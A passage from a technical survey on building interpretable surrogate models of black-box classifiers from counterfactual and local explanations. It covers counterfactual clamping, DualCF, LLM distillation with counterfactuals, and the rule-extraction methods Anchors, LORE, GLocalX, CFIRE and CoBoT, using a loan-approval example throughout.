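| Applicants and the rejected applicants' counterfactuals | 52 | 60.5 | 56.25 |
| Applicants and everyone's counterfactuals | 59.5 | 60.5 | 60 |

The counterfactuals in the second row are all correct, but training on them moves the surrogate's boundary from 1 thousand too high to 3.75 thousand too low. The surrogate now approves people earning 57 thousand, whom the black box rejects. It still agrees with every counterfactual it was trained on, because it approves a salary of 60.5 thousand. But it would also approve a salary of 59.5 thousand, which is an approved applicant's counterfactual and which the black box rejects.

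Lenders are likely to produce data like the second row, because they have to explain rejections and few approved customers ask for an explanation. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) proposed asking for the counterfactual of each counterfactual. The nearest rejected salary to 60.5 thousand is just under 60 thousand, so the surrogate gets two close points on opposite sides of the boundary, as in the third row. This works only if the lender also answers queries about applicants it would approve.

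### A loss that stops at the boundary

Dissanayake and Dutta wanted a remedy that needs only the rejected applicants' counterfactuals. Their method, counterfactual clamping, changes the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Let $s$ be the surrogate's probability of approval for a row, and let $y$ be 1 if the black box approves an ordinary row and 0 if it rejects it. The usual loss is the cross-entropy

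$$L(s,y)=-y\ln s-(1-y)\ln(1-s).$$

Clamping keeps this loss for ordinary rows. For counterfactuals, it uses

$$\ell(s)=\begin{cases}L(s,k)-L(k,k)&\text{if }s\le k,\\0&\text{if }s>k,\end{cases}$$

where $k$ is usually 0.5.

If the surrogate gives a counterfactual a 50% probability of approval, its boundary runs through that point. The usual loss is still 0.69, so training keeps raising the probability, which pushes the boundary back towards the rejected applicants, whereas the clamped loss is already zero. At a probability of 30%, the surrogate wrongly rejects the counterfactual, and the clamped loss is 0.09. Setting $k=1$ restores the usual loss.

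The researchers tested clamping on neural networks with 400 queries and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. They measured fidelity on held-out data and on inputs spread evenly over the input space. In each cell below, the first figure is for the usual loss and the second is for clamping.

| Dataset | Held-out data | Evenly spread inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 91%, 94% | 84%, 91% |
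| COMPAS | 92%, 96% | 94%, 96% |
| Default Credit | 89%, 99% | 95%, 96% |
| HELOC | 91%, 96% | 92%, 94% |

Here the surrogate had the same architecture as the black box. With a different architecture, clamping gained 3 to 7 points on held-out data but nothing on evenly spread inputs for COMPAS and Default Credit.

Clamping relies on counterfactuals lying close to the boundary. With one generator that places them deep inside the approved region, clamping lowered fidelity on evenly spread HELOC inputs from 85% to 78% after 200 queries, probably because the clamped loss lets the surrogate's boundary move right up to the counterfactual. If the counterfactual is at 70 thousand, for example, a surrogate that approves only from 69 thousand upward incurs no penalty on it. MACEM's margin also pushes its pertinent negatives (PNs) past the boundary, so clamping could let the surrogate's boundary move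 too far with them as well.

Ordinary training needs less correction when counterfactuals are available from both sides of the decision boundary. On HELOC, with 100 queries and a known architecture, ordinary training on two-sided counterfactuals reached 94% fidelity. DualCF reached 97%, and clamping on the same data as DualCF reached 98%. Clamping on one-sided counterfactuals, with fewer training points, reached 90%.

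Clamping doesn't transfer directly to trees because it relies on a model that adjusts its probabilities gradually, which CART does not do. Even when Dissanayake and Dutta used a random forest as the black box, the surrogates they trained with clamping were neural networks.

### How many counterfactuals a copy needs

Dissanayake and Dutta also proved how quickly the error can shrink as counterfactuals are added. The line from an input to its closest counterfactual, measured in straight-line distance, meets the boundary at a right angle, which determines the boundary's tangent plane at that point. If the approved region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it lies on one side of each tangent plane. Together, $n$ planes enclose it in a many-sided shape called a polytope, and the surrogate approves everything inside.

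With $d$ features, the expected error of this surrogate satisfies

$$1-\mathbb{E}[\text{fidelity}]=O\!\left(n^{-2/(d-1)}\right)$$

as $n$ grows. The theorem requires two classes, a convex approved region with a smooth boundary, independent random queries, and fidelity measured on inputs spread evenly over the input space.

| Number of features | Error shrinks like | Queries to halve the error | Queries to cut it to a tenth |
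|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $n^{-1}$ | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 21 | $n^{-0.1}$ | 1,024 times as many | 10 billion times as many |

Waveform, one of the datasets in the GBFL experiments, has 21 features. The rate describes only the long run and omits a constant that depends on the boundary. It may also be too pessimistic for real data, since the error of the neural-network surrogates on Adult Income and HELOC fell faster than this.

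Convexity is a strong condition. A lender that approves anyone with a salary of 60 thousand or savings of 100 thousand violates it, because someone halfway between two approved applicants may have 30 thousand in salary and 50 thousand in savings, and is rejected. For neural networks with ReLU units, whose boundaries consist of flat pieces, a second theorem drops the condition. It divides the input space into small cells and assumes that the boundary is flat within each one. If the boundary passes through $c$ cells, the probability of recovering all the pieces is at least

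$$1-c\,(1-v)^n,$$

where $v$ is the smallest share of the input space whose counterfactuals fall in any one of those cells. With $c=100$ and $v=0.01$, the guarantee is only 34% after 500 queries but 99.6% after 1,000.

A black box with a single flat boundary is the easiest case, because one counterfactual reveals the whole boundary. One query would be enough to copy exactly the rule of the lender that approves anyone whose salary exceeds 2.2 times their debt, provided the lender answers for both approved and rejected applicants. But the rule compares salary with debt, so a tree that tests one feature at a time cannot reproduce it exactly. The same problem is larger for the polytope, which has $n$ planes that can each involve all $d$ features.

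### Distilling language models with counterfactuals

Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, tried augmentation with scarce training data. They used between 8 and 512 labelled texts to distil a large language model, the teacher, into a smaller one, the student. In the main experiments, the teacher had 100 million parameters and the student had 44 million. Five of the six tasks involved judging whether a text, such as a film review, was positive or negative, and the sixth involved judging whether a sentence was grammatical.

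For each text, they asked GPT-4o to rewrite it with as few changes as possible to reverse the label, then checked that the new version flipped the teacher's prediction. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the student half as many original texts, each paired with its counterfactual, so the total stayed the same. The table shows accuracy without and then with counterfactuals.

| Task | 8 texts | 64 texts | 512 texts |
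|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 67.1%, 75.8% | 78.9%, 81.2% | 84.6%, 86.0% |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 69.3%, 73.9% | 74.7%, 76.9% | 77.1%, 79.1% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 71.4%, 83.5% | 89.6%, 89.9% | 91.7%, 91.3% |
| Film review snippets (SST2) | 61.7%, 71.9% | 82.0%, 82.7% | 89.9%, 89.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 71.4%, 74.0% | 87.8%, 87.4% | 91.6%, 91.3% |
| Tweets (Sentiment140) | 58.0%, 62.9% | 69.0%, 75.4% | 80.2%, 78.4% |

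Counterfactuals raised accuracy on all six tasks with 8 training texts, but lowered it slightly on four of them with 512. Surrogates for tabular data usually have thousands of training rows, and the black box can label more, so they may already have too much data for counterfactuals to help much.

The student also learned from the teacher's probabilities, and the gains shrank considerably without them. This fits the boundary-shift account. If the teacher gives a counterfactual a probability of 55%, the student can match that number without pushing the point deeper into its class. Training on probabilities would thus have much the same effect as the clamped loss.

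Hamman and colleagues also bound the distance between the two models' boundaries. If each input lies within $\alpha$ of its counterfactual and the student matches the teacher's outputs on both, then both boundaries cross the segment between the two points. If every point on either boundary is also within $\varepsilon$ of such a crossing, every point on one boundary is within $\alpha+\varepsilon$ of the other. In the loan example, a rejected salary of 50 thousand and a counterfactual of 60.5 thousand place the student's boundary within 10.5 thousand of the teacher's. Starting from a salary of 59 thousand narrows this to 1.5 thousand.

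The second assumption, that the surrogate matches the black box on every input and every counterfactual, is hard for a small tree to meet. GBFL is designed to achieve this match, but even on WDBC, where it had its best result with all three points tested, its tree failed for about half of the inputs.

### Question answering

*COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) extended the method to models that read a passage and write an answer. These models have no fixed list of classes, so *COFFEQA* defines a counterfactual as a slightly edited passage that changes the teacher's answer. GPT-4o-mini picks another answer of the same kind, such as a different city, and rewrites the passage to support it.

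Not every edited passage works. The teacher may stick to its original answer, or it may not need the passage to predict the new one. Write $q$ for the question, $c'$ for the edited passage and $a'$ for the intended answer. The researchers keep an example only if

$$\frac{L(a'\mid q,c')\,/\,L(a'\mid q)}{A+\delta}\le 0.3.$$

$L$ is the teacher's loss on the intended answer, computed with and without the passage. $A$ is the overlap between the teacher's answer and the intended one, from 0 to 1, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the passage cuts the loss from 4 to 1 and the teacher gives exactly the intended answer, the score is 0.25, which is low enough to keep the example. With the same losses but an overlap of only 0.5, the score is 0.5, which is too high to keep it.

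Across five datasets, with 16 to 256 examples, the average F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) rose from 66.4 to 69.3 for a student with 220 million parameters and from 66.2 to 67.7 for one with 1.5 billion. The smaller student's overlap with its teacher's answers, which is closer to a measure of fidelity, also rose from 68.5 to 71.5.

But the students without counterfactuals were at a disadvantage, because they were trained only on the examples the teacher was least certain about, and Kehelella and Dutta had found that such examples make poor training data. In a separate test with 100 examples, ordinary distillation scored about 66 when trained on the least certain examples and 72 to 73 when trained on others. With counterfactuals, the averages for both students and three ways of distilling were between 67.7 and 70.5. Choosing easier examples might therefore have helped more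 than adding counterfactuals did.

The students in both studies are language models, which people cannot read the way they can read a decision tree. The main lessons for transparent surrogates are about data: checking each counterfactual against the black box, keeping it together with its input, and using the black box's probabilities if they are available. The accuracy gains may not carry over, because they depend on a student flexible enough to place its decision boundary between each input and its counterfactual.

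### Does boundary shift explain the weak trees of 2020?

Pedapati and colleagues did not investigate why augmentation scored so badly, so any explanation must be inferred from their published scores. Augmentation could in principle shift the boundary, because CART typically places a threshold halfway between neighbouring values, as in the salary example. MACEM can also produce one-sided data, since with a base salary of zero it finds PNs only for rejected applicants.

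However, shift moves the boundary away from the contrast points, which should make a tree more likely to classify them correctly. Augmentation lowered the PN score from the standard tree's 44% to 12% on Sky Survey, and from 29% to 19% on WDBC. The augmented trees gave most PNs the class that the black box had given the input. Shift could cause this error for the PNs on one side of a boundary if they were heavily outnumbered, but it is unlikely to cause it for four fifths of all PNs.

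The other two datasets with PNs, Waveform and Credit Card, fit this explanation better. Augmentation raised their PN scores by 3 and 2 points while local consistency fell, as would happen if the boundary were pushed back towards the inputs. The evidence is weak, though, because 2 points on Credit Card probably amount to four inputs.

A more likely explanation for Sky Survey and WDBC is that the trees were too small, and CART too short-sighted, to use the extra points. Suppose the lender that requires a salary of more than 2.2 times the debt rejects five applicants, each of whom gets a PN with a higher salary (all figures in thousands):

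| Debt | Applicant's salary (rejected) | PN's salary (approved) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39 | 45 |
| 25 | 50 | 56 |
| 30 | 61 | 67 |
| 35 | 72 | 78 |
| 40 | 83 | 89 |

Debt is the same within each pair, so only a split on salary can separate an applicant from his or her PN. The five salary ranges don't overlap, so separating all the pairs takes five splits. A first split at 64 separates only the middle pair and reduces impurity from 0.50 to 0.48. CART would instead start by splitting off a single row at one end, at 42 or 86, because that reduces impurity to 0.44. A neural network could separate all five pairs with one slanted line.

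The augmented trees in the 2020 experiments all had a height below five, which allows at most 15 splits, while the training data contained hundreds or thousands of pairs. For most pairs, such a tree has to put the input and its PN in the same leaf and so give them the same class. GBFL's clauses partly avoid this problem because each one combines several thresholds in a single test.

Two checks would distinguish these explanations. If tree size is the problem, deeper augmented trees should have much higher PN scores. If boundary shift is the problem, the failures should fall mostly on one side of the boundary, and adding the counterfactual of each counterfactual to the training data should remove many of them even without a deeper tree.

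## Global rules assembled from other local explanations, 2018 to 2026

Besides pertinent positives (PPs), pertinent negatives (PNs) and other counterfactuals, local explanations include rules that cover the case being explained and scores for how much each feature mattered. Since 2018, several methods have assembled global rule models from these rules and scores. Most of these methods do not preserve information about which change would reverse a decision.

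### Anchors: rules that are enough for a decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain a decision with a rule that is almost always enough to produce it. One of their anchors for a lending model is "credit score at most 649: bad loan". In general, a rule $A$ that is true for the input $x$ is an anchor if

$$\Pr\bigl[B(z)=B(x)\mid A(z)=1\bigr]\ge\tau,$$

where $B$ is the black box and $z$ is a random row that satisfies the rule. The examples in the paper use $\tau=0.95$. This probability is the rule's precision. Its coverage is the share of all rows to which it applies.

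Many rules can pass the threshold, including one that repeats the whole input, so the method searches for the anchor with the most coverage. It starts from an empty rule, adds one condition at a time and keeps the ten most precise candidates at each step.

On three tabular datasets, anchors were correct on 93% to 99.7% of the test cases they applied to, but an average anchor applied to only 1% to 29% of cases. To describe the whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues select $k$ anchors to cover as many validation cases as possible, adding at each step the anchor that covers the most new cases. In data on released prisoners, a random anchor covered 4.8% of cases, while ten anchors chosen this way covered about half and left the rest unexplained.

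The precision threshold allows anchors to be wrong in the region where counterfactuals lie. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 applicants earn between 55 and 60 thousand, and the lender approves anyone earning 60 thousand or more. The rule "approve if salary is at least 55 thousand" applies to 620 applicants and is right about 600 of them, or 96.8%. The search selects it over the correct rule because it covers more people. But an approved applicant's counterfactual is a salary of 59.5 thousand, which the lender rejects and for which the anchor predicts approval.

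Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, propose a stricter rule that would avoid this error. Anchors averages over the rows that satisfy a rule, whereas Amoukou and Brunel's rules must preserve the decision with high probability at every point they cover. The lender rejects everyone who earns 57 thousand, so a strict rule for approval could not include that salary.

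Anchors also become long near the decision boundary. When a model gave one man a 57% chance of a high income, the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions and would have applied to few other people.

### LORE: a rule with its counterfactuals

LORE, which Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) present in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, returns a rule for the decision and further rules for reversing it. It works in three steps:

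1. It generates about 1,000 rows similar to the input, half of them aimed at each class. A genetic algorithm starts from copies of the input, swaps and randomly changes their values, and keeps the rows that are closest to the input and have the desired class.
2. It trains a decision tree on these rows, with the black box's predictions as labels.
3. It reads the factual rule off the input's path through the tree. The counterfactual rules come from paths to the other class, and LORE keeps those with the fewest conditions that the input fails.

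In the paper's example, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks for a loan of 10,000. The factual rule denies the loan to people aged 25 or younger who have no job and ask for more than 5,000. One counterfactual rule grants the loan to people over 25 who ask for 5,000 or less, and another grants it to clerks who own a car.

A counterfactual rule covers a range of changes, so it contains more information than a single contrast point. However, the rule describes the local tree, and the black box may behave differently. Even on the input being explained, the tree matched the black box only 92.5% of the time on German Credit and 94.2% on COMPAS.

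### GLocalX: merging local rules

*Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) proposed building global explanations from local ones. In a first test on a random forest, merging reduced about 600 local rules to about 50 with comparable fidelity. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues developed the idea into a full method in *GLocalX* (2021).

GLocalX starts with one LORE rule per input, each in its own set. It repeatedly takes the two sets that apply to the most similar groups of rows and tries to merge them, using two operations:

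- **Join** combines rules with the same outcome. It widens the ranges of features that both rules mention and drops the other features. "Age at least 50 and office clerk: deny" and "age at least 40: deny" become "age at least 40: deny".
- **Cut** separates rules with different outcomes that apply to the same row. It leaves the rule with higher fidelity alone and removes the overlap from the other.

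GLocalX keeps a merge only if it improves the Bayesian information criterion, a score that here rewards fidelity and penalises long rules. When no merge improves the score, it stops merging and discards the least faithful rules. If several of the remaining rules apply to an input, the most accurate one determines the class. If none applies, the input gets the majority class.

Setzu and colleagues compared GLocalX with the unmerged local rules and with a tree of at most four levels trained on the black box's predictions. The table shows fidelity, with the reported number of rules in brackets.

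| Dataset and black box | GLocalX | All local rules | Small tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, neural network | 91.2% (5) | 88.0% (6,838) | 90.8% (28) |
| COMPAS, neural network | 75.9% (3) | 62.7% (1,515) | 78.0% (30) |
| COMPAS, random forest | 87.0% (6) | 65.8% (1,515) | 88.6% (30) |
| Tax fraud, random forest | 85.4% (26) | 79.4% (2,013) | 83.6% (28) |
| German Credit, random forest | 78.6% (2) | 76.6% (210) | 79.6% (28) |

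Local rules that work well near their own inputs can evidently work badly together. Merging them helped a lot on COMPAS, but the small tree had higher fidelity than GLocalX in four of the paper's eight comparisons. The main gain from the local explanations was therefore a shorter set of rules, and even that gain may be overstated, because the tree sizes of up to 30 may count nodes instead of rules. A tree with four levels of yes-or-no tests has at most 16 leaves, and each leaf gives one rule.

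GLocalX uses only LORE's factual rules, not its counterfactual ones, so merging can move the point at which a decision flips. Suppose a lender's real salary cutoff is 60 (all amounts in thousands), and two local rules are "salary below 62: reject" and "salary at least 58 and debt below 20: approve". If the rejection rule has higher fidelity, the cut changes the approval rule to "salary at least 62 and debt below 20: approve". The merged rules then contradict every letter that tells a rejected applicant to earn 60.5.

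### CEGA and CFIRE: features that matter together

Many local explainers, including LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates SHAP explanations) and Integrated Gradients, return only a score for each feature. Integrated Gradients adds up a neural network's gradients between a baseline and the input, so it needs access to the network's internals.

CEGA, a method from 2022, turns such scores into rules. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) describes it as first finding sets of features that are often important for the same inputs, then searching for links between the values of those features and the classes. The rules can run from conditions to a class ("if the salary is high, approve") or from a class to conditions ("if approved, the salary is high"). CEGA handles only two classes, and its published code limits each rule to three features because the number of possible sets grows quickly.

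CFIRE, the method that Müller and colleagues propose, avoids this limit. It handles each class separately:

1. It collects the inputs that the black box puts in the class.
2. It runs a local explainer on each input and marks every feature that accounts for more than 1% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. It finds the closed frequent sets of marked features. A set is frequent if it occurs in at least a chosen share of the inputs (1% in the experiments), and closed if adding any other feature would lose some of those inputs.
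4. For each set, it takes the inputs that have all its features marked and draws the smallest box around their values. If the box also contains inputs from other classes, a decision tree of up to seven levels divides it into smaller boxes. CFIRE tolerates a few errors here to keep the trees simple.
5. It selects the box that covers the most inputs of the class, then the one that covers the most of those left, and so on until all are covered. This is the greedy method for the set cover problem.

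The selected boxes, joined by "or", form the rule for the class. If boxes from several classes contain an input, the input gets the class of the most accurate box.

The paper illustrates closed sets with six inputs and five features, which it labels with letters. With loan features instead, an explainer might mark these for six rejected applicants:

| Applicant | Marked features |
|---|---|
| 1 | Balance, credit history, earnings |
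| 2 | Age, balance, debt, earnings |
| 3 | Age, balance, debt, earnings |
| 4 | Age, balance, credit history, earnings |
| 5 | Age, balance, credit history, debt, earnings |
| 6 | Balance, credit history, debt |

If a set must occur in at least half the inputs, 19 sets are frequent. Debt and earnings, for example, occur together for applicants 2, 3 and 5. But age and balance are also marked for all three, so the pair is not closed, and CFIRE uses all four features instead. Balance, credit history and earnings form a closed set, because applicants 1, 4 and 5 have no other marked feature in common. Of the 19 sets, 7 are closed. Using only the closed sets gives CFIRE fewer sets to examine and more specific boxes.

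The tight boxes can leave gaps between classes, and the rules can't be used to check a contrastive explanation whose counterfactual falls in a gap. If the highest rejected salary in the data is 58 thousand and the lowest approved salary is 62 thousand, the boxes end at those values, and a counterfactual salary of 60.5 thousand lies in neither box.

### How well CFIRE imitates its black boxes

Müller and colleagues trained 50 neural networks on each of 14 datasets. For each network, they ran CFIRE with all three explainers and kept the rules that best matched the network's predictions on the inputs used to build them. They compared CFIRE with two versions of Anchors, one with the same number of rules as CFIRE and one with as many as it needed to reach its maximum coverage.

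The table shows average F1 scores on test data for six of the datasets. The scores measure agreement with the network and fall when the rules leave inputs uncovered. Brackets show the average number of rules for CFIRE and for Anchors without a limit.

| Dataset | CFIRE | CEGA | Anchors, same size | Anchors, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 0.86 (14) | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.89 (68) |
| WDBC | 0.88 (3) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.93 (13) |
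| Spambase (email) | 0.87 (9) | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.76 (22) |
| Wine | 0.66 (4) | two classes only | 0.50 | 0.87 (10) |
| Vehicle | 0.55 (19) | two classes only | 0.57 | 0.61 (37) |
| Beans | 0.91 (35) | two classes only | 0.80 | 0.87 (64) |

CFIRE beat Anchors on 13 of the 14 datasets when Anchors was limited to the same size. With no size limit, Anchors had the higher F1 score on eight datasets, but usually needed far more rules. CFIRE produced a rule with better-than-chance precision for every class in all but 13 of the 700 networks. Anchors failed to do so for 564 networks at the same size and for 65 with no size limit.

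CFIRE took between 4 and 290 seconds on average to extract the rules, including the time for all three explainers. On Spambase, CFIRE took 192 seconds, compared with 7,504 for Anchors. Anchors was faster on only one dataset, by half a second.

Müller and colleagues did not compare CFIRE with an ordinary decision tree trained on the networks' predictions. GLocalX had mixed results against such a tree, so this comparison is the most needed to judge whether the local explanations improve fidelity.

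### Using the right features, or flipping at the right point

CFIRE's authors also measured whether the final rules agree with the local explanations. For an input that the rules classify as the black box does, let $R(x)$ be the features in the rules that apply to it and $I(x)$ the features that the explainer marked. The score is the share of the rules' features that the explainer also marked:

$$\frac{|R(x)\cap I(x)|}{|R(x)|}.$$

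CFIRE's average score, the share of a rule's features that the local explainer also marked, was at least 0.70 on every dataset and at least 0.85 on seven. These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, because a feature counts as marked if it receives only 1% of the explainer's total score. If the explainer marks nine features out of ten, rules with randomly chosen features would average about 0.90. The measure also ignores omissions, so a rule that uses only one of nine marked features can score 1.

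Local consistency, the GBFL paper's metric, is instead based on the surrogate's predictions at the contrast points. A surrogate can do well on either measure and badly on the other. The table compares two surrogates for the lender that looks only at salary, using the 1,000 applicants from the first section's loan example and one counterfactual for each. All the applicants are adults, and we assume the explainer marks salary for every one of them.

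| Surrogate | Fidelity | Agreement on features | Agreement on input and counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if salary is at least 63, otherwise reject | 98% | 100% | 58% |
| Approve if salary is at least 60 and age at least 18; reject if salary is below 60 and age at least 18 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The surrogate that splits at 63 uses the right feature with the wrong threshold. The other surrogate includes age, which the lender ignores, but its decision changes exactly where the lender's does.

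The wrong threshold is the more serious fault for a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change. An auditor looking for discrimination may care more about the features, especially if the extra condition concerns sex instead of age.

### When explainers disagree

Different explainers often give different reasons for the same prediction, and none is consistently the best. Researchers call this the disagreement problem. Müller and colleagues measured how it affects the surrogate by running CFIRE with one explainer at a time.

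In one example, they built rules for a network that predicts whether a past blood donor will give blood again, once from LIME's scores and once from Integrated Gradients' scores.

| Explainer | Will not donate | Will donate |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Total given is 250 to 4,250 | Last donation was 1 to 4 months ago and total given is 1,250 to 8,500 |
| Integrated Gradients | Last donation was 0 to 23 months ago and first donation 2 to 98 months ago | Total given is 4,625 to 8,500 |

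Both sets of rules have an F1 score of about 0.90, but they can disagree about the same donor. For a donor who first gave blood 60 months ago, last gave 3 months ago and has given 4,500 millilitres in total, the LIME rules predict another donation and the Integrated Gradients rules predict none. The network makes only one prediction for this donor, so one set of rules must get it wrong.

No explainer was always best. CFIRE produced usable rules for 696 networks with at least one explainer, but only 120 of those networks had a single explainer that gave the best F1 score, precision, coverage and size. CFIRE found no adequate rules for 95 of the 700 networks with KernelSHAP alone, 50 with LIME alone and 26 with Integrated Gradients alone, compared with 13 when it could choose among explainers. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because KernelSHAP and LIME were limited to 300 samples per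 explanation.

Choosing the explainer whose surrogate predicts best is sensible, but it does not show which explanation was right. On WDBC, the rules from LIME reached an F1 score of 0.82, although only 31% of their features were ones that LIME had marked for the input in question. Counterfactuals are easier to check because, even if two generators suggest different changes, one query to the black box per change shows whether it flips the decision.

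Explanations of one prediction can differ even when they come from a single explainer. Amoukou and Brunel point out that several minimal sets of features can each be enough to preserve a prediction, and that these sets can differ a lot. They suggest reporting how often each feature appears across the sets. A surrogate built from only one set would depend on an arbitrary choice.

### When equally accurate black boxes differ

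Two networks can be equally accurate, and even make the same prediction, for different reasons. Because of this, known as the Rashomon effect, a method that explains one network well might fail on another, so Müller and colleagues trained 50 networks per dataset instead of one.

CFIRE's F1 scores varied little between networks, with a standard deviation of 0.05 or less on most datasets. The number of rules varied much more. On HELOC, CFIRE averaged 14 rules with a standard deviation of 10.6, while Anchors without a limit averaged 68 with a standard deviation of 8.8. Müller and colleagues take CFIRE's variation as a sign that it adapts to each network. Part of the variation probably comes from switching between explainers, since the standard deviation on HELOC was only 5.3 to 7.4 with any single explainer.

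The steady F1 scores are good evidence that CFIRE works on more than a few favorable networks, but they do not measure how similar the rules for different networks are. A lender that retrains its model may get the same accuracy and still need a new surrogate, just as many counterfactuals stopped working when Black and colleagues retrained their networks.

### A surrogate that changes when a case contradicts it

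The surrogates described so far do not change after training. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) propose treating a surrogate like a scientific theory. They follow the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which holds that a theory must agree with everything observed but need not be true about what cannot be observed. A surrogate must therefore match the black box on every recorded case, and its maintainers must repair it whenever a new case contradicts it. They must also document how they built and changed it so that outsiders can audit it.

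Their algorithm, CoBoT, records each input with the black box's prediction and up to three features that LIME scores highest in its favour. For each set of features, it keeps a separate group of boxes, each with one class. A new case can lead to three kinds of update:

- If the set of features is new, CoBoT creates a box for it.
- If the case lies outside all the boxes for its features, CoBoT stretches a box of the right class to include it. If that would conflict with earlier cases, it adds a new box.
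- If the case lies in a box of the wrong class, CoBoT dissolves the box and redistributes its cases.

Two cases may also have the same values on the same chosen features but different predictions. CoBoT then allows one more feature per rule and rebuilds the surrogate from all the recorded cases.

Müller and colleagues tested CoBoT on a network that sorts abalone, a kind of sea snail, into three classes. After 4,177 cases, the surrogate matched all the recorded predictions with 20 boxes. It had needed an update for 187 of those cases, or 4.5%.

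This is less impressive than it sounds, because the surrogate cannot classify an abalone by itself. A user must first query the network and run LIME on its prediction to find the right group of boxes. The 20 boxes belong to 16 sets of features, so at least 12 sets have only one box, and for those sets LIME's choice of features already determines the class. LIME also samples at random, so a second run on the same abalone could lead to a different box.

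CoBoT includes a tool that answers contrastive questions by looking for the nearest box of another class with the same features. At least 12 of the 16 sets have no such box. Where one exists, the answer comes from the surrogate's boxes, and someone would still have to check it against the network.

The updating rule could still help with the problem that GBFL addresses, because a lender could record counterfactuals like any other cases. Suppose CoBoT has recorded rejected salaries up to 58 thousand and approved salaries from 62 thousand, and LIME marks only salary. Recording the counterfactuals at 59.5 and 60.5 thousand would extend the two boxes to those values and leave a gap of only 1 thousand around the real cutoff. The surrogate would then agree with every recorded counterfactual, but for a black box with a more complicated boundary, the number of boxes could grow too large for anyone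 to read.
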